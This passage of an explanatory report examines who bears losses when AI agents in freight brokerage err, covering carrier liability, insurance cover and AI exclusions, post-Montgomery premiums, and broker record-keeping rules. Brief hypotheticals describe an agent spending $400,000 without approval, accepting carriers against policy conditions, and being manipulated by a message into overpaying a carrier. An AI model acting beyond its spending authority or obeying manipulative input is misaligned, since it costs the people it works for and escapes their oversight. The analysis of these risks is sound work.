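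An agent that changes routes could make these roles unclear. Suppose a broker's agent reroutes $80,000 of chocolate around a closed road, and the chocolate melts because the longer route passes through extreme heat. The shipper claims from the carrier. The carrier may reply that the broker gave the instruction on the shipper's behalf, so an act of the shipper caused the damage.

If a court accepts this defence, the shipper will have to pursue the broker, whose own terms may limit the claim. If the court rejects it, the carrier will have to pay and may then claim against the broker for the bad instruction. The court might ask whether a careful driver would have questioned the route. The shipper could also argue that a broker controlling the route was acting as a carrier, which could make it liable under Carmack.

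Carmack does little to help the shipper when a thief impersonates a carrier, because the real carrier never received the goods. The shipper will probably turn to its own cargo insurance or the broker instead. The FBI puts the average loss at $273,990 per theft, so a policy that pays up to $100,000 would leave $173,990 uncovered.

### Which insurance might pay?

Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers claims that a firm's professional mistakes caused somebody else a loss. It may not cover the $400,000 air-freight bill, because the forwarder spent its own money. If the forwarder charged the manufacturer for the flights and the manufacturer sued to get the money back, E&O insurance would be more likely to cover the claim.

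Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, explains that cover usually depends on the type of legal claim, not the technology. A single mistake can therefore fall under several policies, each of which may exclude part of the loss.

| Insurance | When it might pay | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and omissions | A shipper sues over an agent's bad advice or booking | An AI exclusion, or a loss that involves no claim |
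| Contingent auto | An injured motorist sues the broker over the carrier it hired | The broker broke the policy's rules for choosing carriers |
| Cyber | A criminal breaks into the agent or steals its data | The agent made the mistake without any attack |
| General liability | A third party claims for injury or property damage | An exclusion for generative AI |
| AI-specific | An AI error listed in the policy causes a loss | The error is not on the list |

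A cyber insurer may also reject a claim for an agent's mistake. Daniel Woods of the insurer Coalition said in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that errors and omissions (E&O) policies might cover some incorrect chatbot answers when cyber policies don't explicitly cover AI incidents. If a manipulative message persuades an agent to overpay a carrier, it's unclear which type of policy would cover the loss. Some cyber policies cover fraud that tricks employees, but the insurer might dispute whether that includes tricking software.

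Before 2026, many policies didn't mention AI, so they might cover its mistakes by default. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard insurance terms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) lists three exclusions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Another removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage under products and completed-operations cover.

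General liability insurance wouldn't normally pay for a mispriced load, so the generative AI exclusions matter more when an agent's decision leads to physical harm. Whether they apply may depend on how the agent works. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* distinguishes software that processes data and makes decisions from generative AI, which creates content. If a scoring formula chose an unsafe carrier that later crashed, and a language model only telephoned the carrier, the broker could argue that generative AI did not cause the crash. That argument would be weaker if the language model had chosen the carrier.

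Exclusions in errors and omissions (E&O) policies could affect freight pricing more directly. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion that applies to the use of AI in communications and to a policyholder's failure to recognise AI content from somebody else. A freight broker whose policy has this exclusion would probably have no E&O cover for an AI agent that emails quotes.

It is unclear how many firms have lost cover. Jeziorski (2026), in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions*, says insurers are rapidly adding exclusions to cyber, errors and omissions, and general liability policies at renewal. LaPorte, in *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies. But insurers may not use an approved exclusion in every policy.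 Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the new standard exclusions, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

Lam argues that insurers might refuse to cover a business at all if they couldn't exclude risks they don't understand. Some insurers may instead sell AI cover for an extra premium. Fenwick says such products are still at an early stage and may cover only specified errors. A large logistics firm could also set up its own insurance company, known as a captive, to cover the gaps. This would spread the cost over time, but the firm would still pay for its own losses.

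### Will brokers still be able to buy insurance?

Tokio Marine Houston Casualty Company argued in *Montgomery* that unpredictable liability could eventually make freight brokers uninsurable. Insurers set premiums by estimating how often losses will happen and how large they will be. Both estimates become less reliable if juries in different states apply different standards of care. Insurers then charge more, offer less cover or leave the market.

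The brief also argued that insurance makes a broker a more attractive target for lawsuits. Federal law requires carriers to have at least $750,000 of liability insurance, a minimum that hasn't changed for more than 30 years. Brokers that choose to insure against injuries may attract claims that exceed the carrier's cover, which gives smaller firms a reason to buy less.

The Court ruled against the insurer's side, whose prediction that prices would rise so far looks more accurate than its prediction that insurers would withdraw. Howden's *Supreme Court Rules Against Caribe Transport* says premiums for brokers' contingent auto and professional liability insurance are rising sharply. FreightWaves' *Post-Montgomery, focus grows on fate of 3PL insurance premiums* reports talk of a fivefold increase, although analysts at TD Cowen thought it was too soon to estimate the effect. Amwins' *Transportation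 Brokers Face New Liability Reality* says insurers are tightening terms instead of leaving the market.

The ruling isn't the only cause. Tokio Marine's brief cited increases of 20% to 30% before the Court decided the case, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the insurance broker Marsh had launched a special programme for freight brokers because affordable cover was already hard to find. If the representative mid-sized broker spends $5 a load on insurance, a fivefold increase would add $20 and roughly double its average loss of $19 a load.

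Contingent auto insurance is usually a backup to the carrier's own policy. In the earlier example of a crash in Ohio, suppose the injured motorist wins $10 million from the broker and the carrier. The carrier's insurer pays $1 million and the carrier has no other money, so the broker owes the remaining $9 million. FreightWaves reports that C.H. Robinson has $135 million of auto liability cover with a deductible of $10 million per claim, so it would pay all $9 million itself. A small broker with a $1 million policy would still owe $8 million and might go bankrupt, leaving the motorist with most of the loss.

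An agent can also put a freight broker's insurance at risk by breaking the policy's conditions. Brown & Brown, an insurance broker, warns that failing to follow a policy's requirements for choosing carriers could jeopardize cover. If a policy required carriers to have six months of operating authority but the agent accepted them after seven days, the insurer might refuse claims on many of the agent's bookings. The freight broker should add the policy's conditions to the agent's rules before the agent starts work and check them at every renewal.

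AI also makes an insurer's estimates harder because, according to Li, an actuary, there is often little record of an agent's actions and its behaviour can vary. A broker could help its insurer estimate the risk by providing error rates from tests and enforcing strict spending limits, and might get better terms in return.

### Records that could settle a dispute

The air-freight dispute would be much easier to resolve if the forwarder had kept the following records.

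| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their arrival times | Whether the tracking data had stopped before the agent bought the flights |
| Model version and instructions | Whether the software had changed shortly before the mistake |
| Limits in force | Whether the agent could spend $400,000 without approval |
| Price calculation | Why flying in replacements looked better than waiting |
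| Alerts, approvals and overrides | Who saw the booking and whether anyone tried to stop it |

The forwarder needs the settings from the day of the booking, not the current ones. It should also keep its own copy, since it may lose access to the supplier's system when the contract ends or the supplier goes out of business. Some records may exist only at the supplier or the AI company, so Foley & Lardner recommends contract terms that guarantee access to decision logs and require the supplier to cooperate with audits.

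US brokers already have to keep a record of each transaction under a federal regulation, 49 CFR 371.3. The record includes the carrier's registration number, the broker's compensation and who paid it, according to *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Requests Public Comments on Broker Transparency Petitions* (Rice and Byrne, 2020). USA Trucker Choice's *Freight Broker Transparency* says brokers must keep these records for three years.

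For the Philadelphia load, the record would show that the shipper paid $2,100 and the carrier received $1,850, but it wouldn't have to include the email the agent read, the model version or the carriers the agent rejected. A broker could therefore comply with the regulation and still be unable to explain a bad price.

The shipper and carrier have had a right to review this record since 1980, according to FreightWaves, but some brokers ask carriers to waive that right. In 2020 two groups representing small trucking businesses asked the federal regulator, FMCSA, to ban these waivers and make brokers share the record automatically within 48 hours of completing a load. Brokers have a commercial reason to resist, because a carrier that learned the shipper had paid $2,100 might hold out for $2,000 next time. The carrier's software could also use hundreds of these records to work out how much each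 broker was willing to pay.

The brokers' trade group asked FMCSA to abolish the requirement, but the agency refused in 2023. FMCSA's *Transparency in Property Broker Transactions* (2024) proposed changes to the regulation, including a duty for brokers to provide the record when a party to the transaction asks for it. The proposal received nearly 7,000 comments. Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker transparency proposal heads to OMB* reports that FMCSA decided to prepare a supplemental proposal instead of finalising the 2024 one, a step agencies usually take when they have changed a rule significantly.

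FMCSA sent the new draft to the White House for review on August 27, 2026, without making the text public. The standard 90-day review period ended on November 25, and a single 30-day extension would take it to December 25. As of early December, FMCSA does not appear to have published the draft. Once the review ends, it still has to publish the proposal and take another round of comments before finalizing the rule.
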